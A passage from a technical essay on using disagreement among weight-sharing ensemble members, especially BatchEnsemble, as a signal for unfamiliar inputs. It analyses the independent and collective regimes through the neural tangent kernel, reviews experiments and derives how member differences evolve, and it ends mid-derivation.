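# Disagreement in weight-sharing ensembles as an uncertainty signal: the independent and collective regimes of the neural tangent kernel

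## Ensembles, disagreement and very wide networks

In machine learning, an ensemble is a group of predictors, called members, whose answers to the same question are combined, usually by averaging. Averaging tends to improve accuracy. An ensemble also provides a measure of how much its members differ on a given input, which a single predictor cannot. Many systems treat a large difference as a sign that the input is unlike the training data and then abstain, meaning that they give no answer or pass the case to a person.

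Ensembles of neural networks take a lot of compute and memory because every member is a complete network with its own weights. A weight-sharing ensemble reduces this by building several members out of one network, sharing most of the weights and using a small set of extra parameters to make each member different. *Embedded Ensembles* (Velikanov, Kail and colleagues, 2022) studied how such ensembles train when the network is very wide. It found an independent regime, in which the members train as if they were separate networks, and a collective regime, in which they move together. The experiments measured accuracy and the correlation between members, but did not test whether the members disagree more on unfamiliar inputs, which is what an abstaining system needs.

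### Why separately trained networks disagree

Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016), in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, introduced the deep ensemble, the usual standard of comparison. They trained several networks of the same design (they recommended five) on the whole training set, each from its own random weights and with the examples shuffled differently, and averaged the predicted probabilities. They found that random starts and shuffling gave enough variety, and that giving each network a different resample of the data, a common way of making members differ, made the results worse.

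Networks with the same design and training data can disagree because a finite training set does not settle which function to learn. Many settings of the weights fit the data equally well, as Fort, Hu and Lakshminarayanan (2019) point out in *Deep Ensembles*, and different random starts lead to different settings. At the training points, training pulls every network towards the same answer. Near those points the networks still mostly agree, since a network's output seldom changes much over a short distance. Further away, training does not penalise them for differing, and each network's output depends partly on its starting weights. In a toy problem with twenty noisy samples of y = x³, Lakshminarayanan and colleagues found that the benefit of combining networks grew with distance from the training points.

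Fort and colleagues also compared separate networks with variants sampled around a single trained network. The variants could have very different weights and still give nearly the same predictions, whereas networks from different random starts gave clearly different predictions. Any method that gets its members from one network may therefore produce members that disagree too little.

Disagreement between ensemble members is not guaranteed to detect unfamiliar inputs, because it is computed without comparing an input with the training inputs. *Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates* (2026) makes this point about networks that stand in for engineering simulations. The usefulness of disagreement on unfamiliar inputs must therefore be tested experimentally. Members that have converged on similar solutions give a narrow spread even when their shared answer is wrong.

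Interpreting the spread also requires knowing what kind of uncertainty it reflects. Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of data or knowledge, so more data can reduce it, whereas aleatoric uncertainty is noise in the outcome and remains however much data is collected. More data would not improve a 50% forecast for a fair coin, but a few hundred more scans might considerably improve a 50% forecast for a scan from an unfamiliar machine. Gillis and Trappenberg (2026), in *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, call the split a modelling convention, since the same variability can count as either kind depending on the model and the features.

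Disagreement is meant to measure epistemic uncertainty, but it captures only part of it. All the members of a deep ensemble see the same data, so their spread reflects the randomness of training but not what a different sample of data would have changed. *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty* (2025) finds in its experiments that the randomness of training appears to be the larger part. This is reassuring for deep ensembles, but less so for a method that gives its members a common starting point.

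### What sharing weights saves

Sharing weights saves a lot of memory. For a layer with n inputs and m outputs, k separate networks need kmn weights. BatchEnsemble, in which each member multiplies the inputs and outputs of a shared layer by its own scalings, needs mn + k(m + n). With four members, 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, separate networks need 4,000,000 weights and BatchEnsemble needs 1,008,000. For a whole image classifier, *Is BatchEnsemble a Single Model?* (Zamyatin, Indri and colleagues, 2026) reports 11.17 million parameters in a single network, 44.71 million in four separate ones and 11.22 million in a BatchEnsemble of four. The saving in training time was much smaller. When every member was trained on all the data, the BatchEnsemble took 61 minutes, the four separate networks took 75 and the single network took 15.

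Separate networks differ because they start from different random weights and train independently. Sharing weights interferes with both, because the shared weights have only one random start and training any member changes weights that all the others use. Gillis and Trappenberg, in a survey of ensembles that need fewer computing resources, identify the resulting loss of diversity as the recurring difficulty with these methods.

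### Measuring disagreement

For a numerical prediction the natural measure is the variance across members. With M members, where fₘ(x) is the prediction of member m at input x and f̄(x) is the average prediction:

V(x) = (1/M) Σₘ (fₘ(x) − f̄(x))²

If each member also predicts the variance of the outcome noise, σₘ²(x), the total predicted variance is the average of σₘ²(x) over the members plus V(x). The average represents outcome noise and V(x) represents epistemic uncertainty.

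For a classifier, one can simply count differing labels. The disagreement between two members over N inputs is the share on which their top-ranked classes differ:

D = (1/N) × (number of inputs on which the two labels differ)

For an ensemble with more than two members, D is the average over pairs. On a single input, it is the share of pairs that predict different labels. Less accurate networks can disagree more simply because they make more mistakes, so Fort and colleagues divide D by the error rate before comparing methods.

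Counting labels throws away the probabilities. The measure that keeps them starts from entropy, which is zero when a prediction puts everything on one class and largest when it spreads evenly over all of them:

H(p) = −Σ_c p_c ln p_c

Let pₘ be the probabilities from member m and p̄ their average. Disagreement is then the entropy of the average prediction minus the average entropy of the members:

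I(x) = H(p̄) − (1/M) Σₘ H(pₘ)

This quantity has several names. It is the mutual information between the label and the choice of member, or how much one would learn about the predicted label by finding out which member predicted it. In active learning, where a system picks the examples for people to label next, it is called BALD (Bayesian Active Learning by Disagreement). Zamyatin and colleagues call it the Jensen–Shannon divergence.

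An example with two members and two classes shows how this difference behaves. If both members give 50/50, the average is also 50/50. The average and each member then have entropy ln 2 = 0.693, so the difference is zero. If one member gives 99/1 and the other 1/99, the average is still 50/50 with entropy 0.693, but each member has an entropy of only 0.056, so the difference is 0.637. The table also includes a pair of members that mildly favour opposite classes. Its variance column is for the probability of the first class.

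| Members | Entropy of the average | Average entropy | Mutual information | Variance | Labels differ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50/50 and 50/50 | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0 | 0 | no |
| 99/1 and 1/99 | 0.693 | 0.056 | 0.637 | 0.240 | yes |
| 60/40 and 40/60 | 0.693 | 0.673 | 0.020 | 0.010 | yes |

The averaged prediction is the same in every row, so a score computed only from the average cannot distinguish these cases. The last row shows a weakness of mutual information that Gillis and Trappenberg also describe. When the members' predictions are spread out, mutual information stays small even if the predictions differ. By the label count, that pair disagrees as completely as the confident one, so a figure for "disagreement" is hard to interpret without knowing which measure produced it. In practice, the subtraction also does not cleanly isolate epistemic uncertainty. *Calibrated selective prediction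 using deep ensembles for thyroid nodule ultrasound classification* (2026) uses mutual information to decide when to withhold a result, but treats it only as a proxy.

### From a score to a decision

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection means flagging inputs unlike those in the training data. Researchers usually test it by training a classifier on one image dataset, then checking whether some score separates held-out images in that dataset from images in another.

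Disagreement should be compared with the maximum softmax probability, the probability that the classifier gives to its top class. (Softmax turns a network's raw outputs into probabilities.) A system using this score rejects an input when the score falls below a threshold. The score needs only one network, so disagreement is worth the extra computation only if it adds information. An ensemble can also use this score, by taking the top probability of its averaged prediction. Zamyatin and colleagues grade OOD detection this way and report the Jensen–Shannon divergence separately. A good detection result for an ensemble may therefore be no evidence about its disagreement.

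Two measures summarise how well a score separates the collections. The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that a randomly chosen OOD input gets a more uncertain score than a randomly chosen familiar one. Perfect separation gives an AUROC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5. The FPR95 (false positive rate at 95%) is the share of OOD inputs that the system accepts when the threshold is set to accept 95% of familiar inputs, so a lower value is better.

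AUROC and FPR95 depend only on the order of the scores, so dividing every score by a hundred would leave both unchanged. Small disagreement can therefore still be useful. *Quantifying the Uncertainty of Foundation Models with Singular Value Ensembles* (2026) reports a method that produced less mutual information overall than a deep ensemble, yet its average on OOD images was 3.4 times its average on familiar ones, compared with 3.2 times for the deep ensemble. This ratio is not a detection rate, but it shows why the raw size of the disagreement can mislead.

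A classifier that can abstain is judged by its error rate on the inputs it answers. The share of inputs it answers is called coverage. Suppose a classifier gets 100 of 1,000 cases wrong, and abstains on the 200 with the highest uncertainty. If those 200 contain 60 of the errors, coverage is 80% and the error rate on the rest falls from 10% to 5%. An uncertainty score unrelated to correctness would discard right and wrong answers in equal proportion, leaving the error rate at 10%. Varying the uncertainty threshold gives a curve of error rate against coverage.

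Detecting errors differs from detecting unfamiliar inputs. If a familiar input has two equally likely outcomes, well-trained members all predict 50/50 and their disagreement is zero, though the system will be wrong half the time. The entropy of the average prediction would flag that input, but a novelty detector such as disagreement should not, because the input is familiar.

### The neural tangent kernel

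To find out what sharing does to the members, one needs to know how training on one input changes the output at another. A single gradient step is enough to show it. Let f(x) be the output of a network at input x, and let ∇f(x) be its gradient, the list of rates at which that output changes as each weight changes. Take one training example x′ with target y′ and the squared loss ½(f(x′) − y′)². A step with learning rate η changes the weights by

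Δw = −η (f(x′) − y′) ∇f(x′)

For a small step, the output at any other input x then changes by the inner product of ∇f(x) with Δw:

Δf(x) ≈ −η Θ(x, x′) (f(x′) − y′), where Θ(x, x′) = ∇f(x) · ∇f(x′)

The function Θ is the neural tangent kernel (NTK). It measures how much correcting the error at x′ changes the output at x, with zero meaning no change.

For example, the straight line f(x) = a + bx has gradient (1, x), so Θ(x, x′) = 1 + xx′. Suppose the prediction at x′ = 1 is too low by 1 and the learning rate is 0.1. One step raises the line by 0.2 at x = 1 and by 0.4 at x = 3, and does not change it at x = −1. The kernel stays fixed because the gradient does not depend on a or b. In a neural network, the gradient depends on the weights, so the kernel is random at the start and changes during training.

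Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2018), in *Neural Tangent Kernel*, proved that both complications vanish as the layers of a network grow infinitely wide. Velikanov and colleagues build on three facts about this limit:

- At the start, the network's output is a draw from a Gaussian process: its values at any set of inputs follow a joint bell-curve distribution. The output adds up a great many small random contributions, and the central limit theorem does the rest.
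- The kernel at the start is deterministic. Two networks of the same design have different random weights and different outputs, but the same Θ.
- The kernel stays constant during training. Each weight has to move so little that the gradients hardly change.

The kernel of a finite network drifts during training, but it drifts less as the network gets wider. In *Wide Neural Networks of Any Depth Evolve as Linear Models*, Lee, Xiao and colleagues (2019) trained networks with three hidden layers on 128 images of digits for about 131,000 steps, and the relative change in the kernel fell roughly in proportion to one over the width. Practical networks also learn new internal features. The infinite-width limit leaves out this important process, because a network whose kernel never changes learns no new features.

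With a constant kernel and squared loss, the end of training has an exact formula. For a single training point, where f₀ is the untrained network and f∞ the fully trained one:

f∞(x) = f₀(x) + [Θ(x, x′) / Θ(x′, x′)] (y′ − f₀(x′))

At x = x′ the random start cancels and every network outputs y′. At an input where Θ(x, x′) is zero, the network keeps the output it had before training. He, Lakshminarayanan and Teh (2020), in *Bayesian Deep Ensembles via the Neural Tangent Kernel*, give the version for a whole training set, with inputs X and targets Y:

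f∞(x) = f₀(x) + Θ(x, X) Θ(X, X)⁻¹ (Y − f₀(X))

This is a precise version of the informal account of deep ensembles, in which members agree on the training data but their predictions elsewhere still depend on their random initializations. The resulting spread is not a degree of belief, though. Lee and colleagues show that when all the layers train, the spread of trained networks does not in general match the posterior of any probabilistic model, so the theory alone does not guarantee that the spread is the right size.

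### Two separate questions

Whether the formula carries over to a weight-sharing ensemble depends on whether its members are independent. Velikanov and colleagues split independence into two conditions. The untrained outputs of different members must be independent random quantities, and a gradient step that reduces one member's loss must not change the other members' outputs. The second condition concerns the same kind of inner product as before, now between the gradients of two different members over the weights they share. Separate networks meet both conditions because they share no weights. Surprisingly, members of one network can meet either condition in the infinite-width limit, depending on how the designer sets their scalings at the start.

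Even if an ensemble's members are independent, their disagreement may not be informative. For example, if the members differ only by independent random noise that is equally strong on every input, their disagreement can't be used to identify unfamiliar inputs. To be useful, disagreement has to be larger where the ensemble lacks data. For a weight-sharing ensemble, we therefore need to find out both whether its members are independent and whether independence makes their disagreement rise on the inputs where the system should abstain.

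## BatchEnsemble in the infinite-width limit: the independent and collective regimes

*BatchEnsemble* (Wen, Tran and Ba, 2020) proposed a substitute for a deep ensemble that needs less computation and memory, and Velikanov and colleagues devote most of their analysis to this design. Each layer has one weight matrix W that all members share. Each member also has two short lists of numbers, r and s, with one entry of r for every input of the layer and one entry of s for every output. The member's weight matrix is W with the entry in row i and column j multiplied by rᵢsⱼ. The program doesn't need to build this matrix, because multiplying the layer's inputs by r and its outputs by s gives the same result.

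Wen and colleagues initialized r and s as random signs, +1 or −1, so the members' initial weights have the same absolute values and differ only in sign. Wen and colleagues described this initialization as pseudo-independent. The infinite-width limit shows when pseudo-independence is as good as real independence.

### The layer and its training

Velikanov and colleagues attach the scalings to neurons. Let h_αi be the signal that neuron i sends to the next layer in member α, and let N be the number of neurons in its layer. Neuron j of the next layer computes

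z_αj = (1/√N) Σᵢ h_αi Wᵢⱼ + bⱼ

h_αj = u_αj φ(v_αj z_αj)

The function φ is the activation, for example ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The input scaling v acts before the activation and the output scaling u acts after it. In the notation of Wen and colleagues, v is the s of this layer and u is the r of the next one. W and b have no α because all members share them. Velikanov and colleagues left the network's inputs and final outputs unscaled. A colour image has only three input channels, so a few unlucky scalings there could make one member's gradients far larger than another's. In their experiments, training with such scalings often diverged.

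All M members see the same batch of training examples, and each has its own loss L_α. A training step moves a member's scalings according to its own loss alone, but moves the shared weights, written w, according to everyone's:

Δu_α = −η_u ∂L_α/∂u_α

Δw = −η_w (γ(M)/M) Σ_α ∂L_α/∂w

The same rule applies to v_α as to u_α. The factor γ(M) scales the members' combined gradient. The shared weights follow the average gradient when γ(M) = 1 and the sum when γ(M) = M.

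The kernel argument for a single network now carries over, with an extra sum over members. For a batch of B examples x_b with targets y_b, the output of member α at any input x changes at the rate

df_α(x)/dt = −(1/B) Σ_b Σ_β Θ_αβ(x, x_b) ∂L/∂f_β(x_b)

For the squared loss, the last factor is simply the error of member β on example b. The kernel has two parts:

Θ_αβ(x, x′) = (γ(M)/M) Θ_αβ^shared(x, x′) + δ_αβ Θ_α^own(x, x′)

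Θ_αβ^shared is the inner product of the output gradients of members α and β with respect to the shared weights. Θ_α^own is the inner product of member α's output gradients with respect to its own scalings, and δ_αβ is 1 when α and β are the same member and 0 otherwise. Two different members can therefore influence each other only through Θ_αβ^shared, which is then called the cross-member kernel. If this kernel is zero for every pair of different members, each member learns only from its own errors.

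A toy case shows how two members can share weights without interfering with each other. Take a last layer with four shared weights in which every neuron's activation is 1, so that f_α = ½ Σⱼ u_αj wⱼ. Let one member have output scalings (+1, +1, −1, −1) and the other (+1, −1, +1, −1). Their gradients are ½(1, 1, −1, −1) and ½(1, −1, 1, −1), and the inner product is ¼(1 − 1 − 1 + 1) = 0, so a gradient step that corrects one member leaves the other's output unchanged. If all the scalings were +1, the inner product would be 1 and each step would change both outputs equally. With random signs on N neurons, the inner product is an average of N random signs, so its magnitude is typically about 1/√N, or 0.01 for 10,000 neurons.

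### From one layer to the next

In a deep network, the signals have already passed through other shared layers, which could have made the members alike. Velikanov and colleagues track this with two recursions that omit the biases, one for the covariance between members and one for the kernel. U₁ is the mean of a layer's output scalings at the start of training, and U₂ is the mean of their squares.

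Let C_αβ^l(x, x′) be the covariance, over random initializations, between the value z of a neuron in layer l when member α receives x and its value when member β receives x′. The members do not yet differ in the first layer, so the covariance there is x·x′/N₀, where N₀ is the number of network inputs.

To get from layer l to layer l + 1, multiply the two sums that define z_αj and z_βj and average over the random weights. The weights are independent, with mean zero and variance one, so only the terms in which both sums use the same weight survive. There are N of these terms and the two factors of 1/√N multiply to 1/N, which leaves the average for a single neuron:

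C_αβ^(l+1)(x, x′) = E[u_α u_β] · E[φ(v_α z) φ(v_β z′)]

Here (z, z′) is a Gaussian pair with the covariances of layer l. For a member paired with itself, E[u_α u_α] is U₂. Two different members have independent scalings, so E[u_α u_β] is U₁².

The kernel at layer l + 1 collects gradients over two groups of shared weights. For a weight that enters layer l + 1, the gradient is just the incoming signal h/√N, so the inner product over these weights equals the covariance above. Gradients over earlier weights have to pass back through the neurons of layer l, and each picks up a factor u v φ̇(vz) on the way, where φ̇ is the slope of the activation. For two different members this gives

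Θ_αβ^(l+1)(x, x′) = U₁² · E[v_α φ̇(v_α z) v_β φ̇(v_β z′)] · Θ_αβ^l(x, x′) + C_αβ^(l+1)(x, x′)

with Θ standing for the shared part. (Velikanov and colleagues take the two v factors out of the average and write them as the squared mean of the input scalings. In general that step is not exact, because the slope depends on v as well, but it makes no difference when U₁ is zero.)

Every term for two different members contains the factor U₁². If the output scalings of the last hidden layer have mean zero, the covariance between the members' outputs and the cross-member kernel are therefore both zero, regardless of the earlier layers. A member's covariance with itself has the positive factor U₂ instead, so each member still starts with its own random output and still learns.

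The last hidden layer determines whether the members are independent, because a non-zero mean there can make them correlated again. Even if the earlier scalings have made two members' signals completely independent, both members' activations still have a positive average because ReLU never outputs a negative number. Output scalings with a positive mean carry this common part through to the outputs.

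### The two theorems

Velikanov and colleagues state the result as two theorems for a network with L hidden layers. The shared weights start as independent standard Gaussians, and each layer's scalings are independent random numbers with finite variance that are not all zero. The layer widths go to infinity one at a time, starting from the first layer.

Theorem 1 concerns the members' outputs before training:

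- All the outputs together follow a Gaussian process with mean zero.
- If U₁ = 0 in the last hidden layer, the outputs of different members have zero covariance at every pair of inputs. As they are jointly Gaussian, they are then independent.
- If U₁ ≠ 0 there, and the activation is non-negative, non-decreasing and locally Lipschitz (its slope stays bounded over any finite range), the covariance is positive. This holds for all non-zero inputs when L > 1, and for linearly independent inputs when L = 1.

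Theorem 2 concerns the kernel, also before training:

- The kernel converges to a fixed, non-random value.
- If U₁ = 0 in the last hidden layer, the cross-member kernel is zero at every pair of inputs.
- If U₁ ≠ 0 there, and the activation is of the kind just described, the cross-member kernel is positive at every pair of inputs with x·x′ > 0.

ReLU and the standard sigmoid both meet the condition on the activation. Without this condition, the members can be independent even when U₁ is not zero. The hyperbolic tangent, for instance, takes negative values as often as positive ones. If the last hidden layer's input scalings are symmetric around zero, the average of tanh(vz) over v is zero for every z, and the recursions then imply that the members are independent. With ReLU, the same input scalings do not make the members independent, because the average of φ(vz) over v is proportional to |z|.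 Velikanov and colleagues therefore place a BatchEnsemble that has only input scalings in the collective regime.

In the independent regime, the kernel between different members is zero everywhere and their starting outputs are uncorrelated. The ensemble is then equivalent to a set of separately trained networks of the same design, each with its own scalings. In the collective regime, the kernel between at least one pair of different members is not zero everywhere. Velikanov and colleagues note that this does not strictly prove that the members interact on a given dataset, since the contributions of different training examples could in principle cancel.

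Both theorems describe the network before training. Independence lasts during training only if the kernel also stays constant, for which Velikanov and colleagues give what they call a non-rigorous argument. They expand the average kernel in powers of training time. Each coefficient is an average of products of outputs and their derivatives, and a conjecture by Dyer and Gur-Ari (2019), in *Asymptotics of Wide Networks from Feynman Diagrams*, bounds how such averages scale with width. If the conjecture holds, the kernel drifts by an amount of order 1/N. Velikanov and colleagues show that inserting scalings does not weaken this bound, but only for networks without non-linear activations.

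Dyer and Gur-Ari proved the conjecture for networks with linear activations, for networks with one hidden layer and a smooth activation, and for ReLU networks when all inputs are equal. *On the asymptotics of wide networks with polynomial activations* (2020) adds that numerical results seem to support it for various deeper non-linear networks. The bound on the drift loosens with time, so longer training may need a wider network.

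A later result makes the gap look less serious. Yang and Littwin (2021) proved in *Tensor Programs IIb* that the kernel stays fixed during training for any architecture expressible in a formal language called Tensor Programs, including architectures with arbitrary weight sharing. BatchEnsemble reuses a matrix and multiplies vectors entry by entry, and the language can express both operations. The theorem therefore probably covers BatchEnsemble, though Yang and Littwin do not treat this case.

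Yang (2019) points out in *Scaling Limits of Wide Neural Networks with Weight Sharing* that taking the widths to infinity one at a time is also unrealistic, because the layers of real networks have similar widths. The order can change the result, as it does when the last layer averages over all neurons instead of applying random weights. The networks in the two theorems end in random weights, so this exception does not apply to them.

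### How correlated collective members are

The theorems separate zero from non-zero, but the recursions also give the size of the correlation. Take ReLU and output scalings only, and feed the same input to two members. Let c be the correlation between their values of z in some layer. A member's variance is multiplied by U₂/2 from one layer to the next, and the covariance between the members becomes U₁²/2 times the old variance times κ(c), where

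κ(c) = [√(1 − c²) + c(π − arccos c)] / π

This is the normalised covariance of two ReLU outputs whose inputs have correlation c. It equals 1 at c = 1 and 1/π, about 0.32, at c = 0. Dividing the covariance by the variance gives

c_next = (U₁²/U₂) · κ(c)

Suppose the initial scalings are drawn from a Gaussian with mean 1 and standard deviation 0.5. Then U₁ = 1, U₂ = 1 + 0.25 = 1.25, and U₁²/U₂ = 0.8. The first layer is identical for both members, so c starts at 1, and the first hidden layer reduces it to 0.8 × 1 = 0.80. Since κ(0.80) = 0.827, the second reduces it to 0.8 × 0.827 = 0.66, and the next two reduce it to 0.58 and 0.53. The table repeats the calculation for other initial scalings.

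| Starting scalings | U₁²/U₂ | 1 hidden layer | 2 layers | 3 layers | 4 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| N(1, 0.1²) | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| N(1, 0.5²) | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.66 | 0.58 | 0.53 |
| N(1, 0.75²) | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.45 | 0.37 | 0.34 |
| Signs, +1 with probability 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.11 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| Signs, +1 with probability 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

All the rows but the last belong to the collective regime, but their ensembles are very different. Members start as near copies with N(1, 0.1²) but are almost uncorrelated with lopsided signs, and might then be indistinguishable from independent members in an experiment. Extra depth does not remove the correlation, which for N(1, 0.5²) levels off at about 0.47, the value of c at which 0.8 × κ(c) = c.

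The expected variance across members, relative to the variance of a single member's output, is proportional to 1 − c. Before training, these members have a correlation of c = 0.53, so their expected variance is 47% of what it would be if they were independent.

For four hidden layers with N(1, 0.5²), the kernel recursion gives a cross-member kernel at a single input that is about 0.28 times a member's own kernel over the shared weights. When one member corrects an error at that input through the shared weights, every other member's prediction there moves about 28% as far in the same direction.

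This also explains which γ(M) to use. Suppose that all M members make the same error on an example. In the independent regime, only a member's own gradient changes its output, and the update of the shared weights divides that gradient by M, so setting γ(M) = M makes the member train as fast as a separate network. In the collective regime, the other members' gradients also change its output in the same direction. With γ(M) = M and a relative kernel of 0.28, a member among four would move 1 + 3 × 0.28 = 1.84 times as far as it would alone, and a member among fifty would move almost 15 times as far. Setting γ(M) = 1 keeps the movement bounded as M grows. One sentence in the paper by Velikanov and colleagues reverses the two choices, but their derivation gives M for the independent regime and 1 for the collective.

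Practitioners have used most of the starting scalings in the table. Wenzel, Snoek and colleagues (2020), in *Hyperparameter Ensembles for Robustness and Uncertainty Quantification*, searched over Gaussians centred on one and over signs with a 0.5 or 0.75 chance of +1, and found that performance was sensitive to the choice. *Combining Ensembles and Data Augmentation can Harm your Calibration* (2020) reports standard deviations of 0.5 for CIFAR-10 and 0.75 for CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. The two CIFAR datasets contain small photographs in 10 and 100 classes, while ImageNet has more classes and larger images.

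The code setting "random_sign_init" has a misleading name. A negative value such as −0.5 produces a Gaussian centred on one with a standard deviation of 0.5, not random signs. Fredsgaard and Schmidt (2025), in *On Joint Regularization and Calibration in Deep Ensembles*, found this ambiguity in a published description of a very large vision model. A reader who took the name literally would put that model in the wrong regime.

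### Experiments with networks of finite width

Velikanov and colleagues tested the theory on CIFAR-100 with a convolutional network that had four hidden layers of 64, 128, 256 and 512 filters, trained for 500 or 1,000 epochs. Their main experiment drew the initial scalings from N(p, 1 − p²) and varied p. The mean square of the scalings is 1 for every p, so the size of the signals stays the same while U₁²/U₂ = p² changes. At p = 1 every scaling is 1 and the members are identical, while at p = 0 an infinitely wide ensemble is in the independent regime.

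The results fell into two distinct groups, one with p ≤ 0.55 and the other with p ≥ 0.65. In the low-p group, the correlation between members hardly depended on p. Ensemble accuracy rose up to seven members and then fell, and individual members became less accurate as the ensemble grew, even on the training set. In the high-p group, members fitted the training set as well as possible at every ensemble size, their correlation increased with p, and ensemble accuracy kept rising on average as the ensemble grew. Velikanov and colleagues describe these members as samples from the vicinity of one good model. Near p = 0.6, the ensemble switched from one pattern to the other at about ten members.

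The jump near p = 0.6 must come from training, because neither the theorems nor the starting correlation can account for it. In the theorems, every p other than zero is collective in the infinite-width limit for an activation such as ReLU. The starting correlation rises only gradually around 0.6. With output scalings only and four hidden layers, the ReLU recursion gives 0.12 at p = 0.55, 0.14 at p = 0.60 and 0.18 at p = 0.65. Part of the jump may come from the set-up, since Velikanov and colleagues used γ(M) = M throughout, which raises the effective learning rate of larger ensembles in the collective regime. They say this is why individual members in the high group became more accurate on test images as the ensemble grew.

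The best size of seven also differs from the infinite-width limit, where accuracy would keep growing with every added member. At finite width, the cross-member kernel is small but not zero, so each new member disturbs the others a little. Velikanov and colleagues varied the network's width from a quarter of the original to four times it, and the best number of members increased with width. For the same total number of parameters, BatchEnsembles of the best size were slightly more accurate than ensembles of separate networks.

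Measurements of the kernel before training support this explanation. For each width, Velikanov and colleagues divided the mean square of the cross-member kernel by the mean square of a member's own kernel. In the independent regime this ratio fell as 1/width, so the typical size of the cross-member kernel fell as 1/√width, as in the toy case with random signs. In the collective regime, with scalings of mean 1/√2, the ratio stayed constant.

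They also compared the combined influence of m other members on a given member with that member's influence on itself, again as a ratio of squares. The ratio grew as m/width in the independent regime, where the members' influences have random directions and partly cancel, and as m² in the collective regime, where they have the same direction and add up. On this measure, a network twice as wide can hold twice as many independent members with the same interference.

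Velikanov and colleagues measured the angle between different members' gradients over the shared weights during training. The gradients came closer to being perpendicular as the network got wider when the scalings were centred on zero, but were in general not perpendicular when the scalings were shifted. The effects of γ(M) also matched the predictions. With γ(M) = M, members of small and large ensembles followed almost the same path in the early epochs, and they did so for longer in a network four times as wide. Setting γ(M) = 1 in the independent regime reduced final accuracy only slightly, probably because 1,000 epochs were enough to make up for slow learning.

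Removing some of the scalings tested the special role of the output side. With only output scalings, accuracy and correlation were about the same as with both kinds. With only input scalings, the members became more correlated and the ensemble less accurate, as the recursions predict. Velikanov and colleagues found the same two patterns in Monte Carlo dropout, which uses random masks instead of learned scalings. However, when only the last hidden layer had trained scalings, the members converged on nearly identical predictions. The theory doesn't cover designs such as MIMO, a network with several inputs and outputs, because some of its weights change too much in training.

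Fredsgaard and Schmidt provide a separate check, using a different network with four members on CIFAR-10. Disagreement, measured as mutual information, was 0.007 for scalings from N(1, 0.1²), 0.026 for N(1, 0.5²) and 0.106 for random signs, compared with 0.086 for a deep ensemble. This is the order the starting correlations suggest. However, the comparison is confounded by training length, because an automatic stopping rule ended training after about 12 to 14 epochs with the Gaussian scalings and after about 40 with random signs. Although the random-sign ensemble disagreed more than the deep ensemble, its error rate was higher, at 7.9% against 6.7%.

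The same study contains more direct evidence that members influence each other. In some runs, Fredsgaard and Schmidt withheld a different 2% of the images from each member, so that the other members still trained on them. With Gaussian scalings, a member did about as well on its withheld images as on its training images, and much worse on the test set. It had evidently learned about the withheld images from the other members, through the shared weights. With random signs, members did worse on their withheld images than on their training images, as is usual.

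The collective regime can still be useful when the goal is accuracy. In *TabM*, Gorishniy, Kotelnikov and Babenko (2024) built a BatchEnsemble of 32 members for tabular data and compared several variants on 46 datasets. The most accurate variant started all the scalings at 1 except those on the network's inputs. The scalings in the last hidden layer then have mean 1, so by the theorems the ensemble is collective with the ReLU activation that *TabM* uses. On average, this variant was more accurate than one with random signs everywhere and one with no shared weights. Gorishniy and colleagues attribute the benefit of sharing to regularisation, meaning that it keeps the members from fitting noise. But a system that abstains when its members disagree needs that disagreement to signal uncertainty, which accuracy does not measure.

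Velikanov and colleagues did not test out-of-distribution detection or abstention. They measured the correlation between members using only whether each member was right or wrong on ordinary test images. Two members that give different wrong answers therefore count as agreeing, although a system that abstains on disagreement would count them as disagreeing. Wen and colleagues did test BatchEnsemble on images from unfamiliar classes, where it was less overconfident than a single network. But they measured the entropy of the predictions, so their result does not show how much of the extra uncertainty came from disagreement.

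## What the limit predicts for disagreement on unfamiliar inputs

Velikanov and colleagues derived an equation for how each member's output changes during training. They did not subtract one member's equation from another's, but doing so takes a few lines and gives an equation for the disagreement between the two members. This derivation assumes squared loss, a kernel that stays constant during training, and members that all draw their scalings from the same distributions.

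### The difference between two members

In the infinite-width limit, the last assumption gives every member the same kernel with itself, A(x, x′), and every pair of different members the same kernel, B(x, x′). Both include the factor γ(M)/M on the shared weights. Let n be the number of training examples and e_α(x_b) = f_α(x_b) − y_b the error of member α on example b. The equation for one member's output becomes

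df_α(x)/dt = −(1/n) Σ_b [A(x, x_b) e_α(x_b) + B(x, x_b) Σ_{β≠α} e_β(x_b)]

Averaging over the M members gives the equation for the ensemble's mean prediction f̄, which trains with the kernel A + (M − 1)B:

df̄(x)/dt = −(1/n) Σ_b [A(x, x_b) + (M − 1) B(x, x_b)] (f̄(x_b) − y_b)

Now let d(x) = f_α(x) − f_β(x) be the difference between two members. The errors of the other M − 2 members enter both equations through the same kernel B, so they cancel. This leaves A − B multiplied by e_α − e_β, and the label y_b cancels in e_α − e_β. Writing D = A − B,

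rate of change of d(x) = −(1/n) Σ_b D(x, x_b) d(x_b)

If the matrix D(X, X) over the training inputs X is invertible, the difference at the end of training is

d∞(x) = d₀(x) − D(x, X) D(X, X)⁻¹ d₀(X)

At a training input, the two terms cancel and the members agree. At other inputs, the members can still differ in both regimes. With B = 0, the formula for this difference is the known one for separate networks. The variance across members, V(x), depends only on these differences because it equals the sum of (f_α(x) − f_β(x))² over all ordered pairs, divided by 2M².

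Because the labels cancel, an ensemble trained on correct labels and one trained on shuffled labels would show the same amount of disagreement at any given input. Disagreement in this limit depends on where the training inputs lie, not on how hard the task is, so it might detect unfamiliar inputs but cannot detect ambiguous ones.

The same equation also describes random network distillation, which needs no ensemble. This method trains one network to copy the outputs of a fixed, random network and treats a large copying error as a sign of novelty. Zanger, Wu and colleagues showed in *On the Equivalence of Random Network Distillation, Deep Ensembles, and Bayesian Inference* (2026) that in the infinite-width limit this error decays by the equation above, with the ordinary NTK in place of D, and that half its expected square equals the variance of a deep ensemble at the same input. They trained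 small networks on 10 points and tested them on 5,000, and the two quantities got closer as the networks got wider.

### An example with one training input

Suppose there is a single training input x′, with D(x′, x′) = 1 and D(x, x′) = k for some test input x. Before training, the difference between two members has variance s² at both inputs and correlation k between them. After training it is d₀(x) − k d₀(x′), whose variance is

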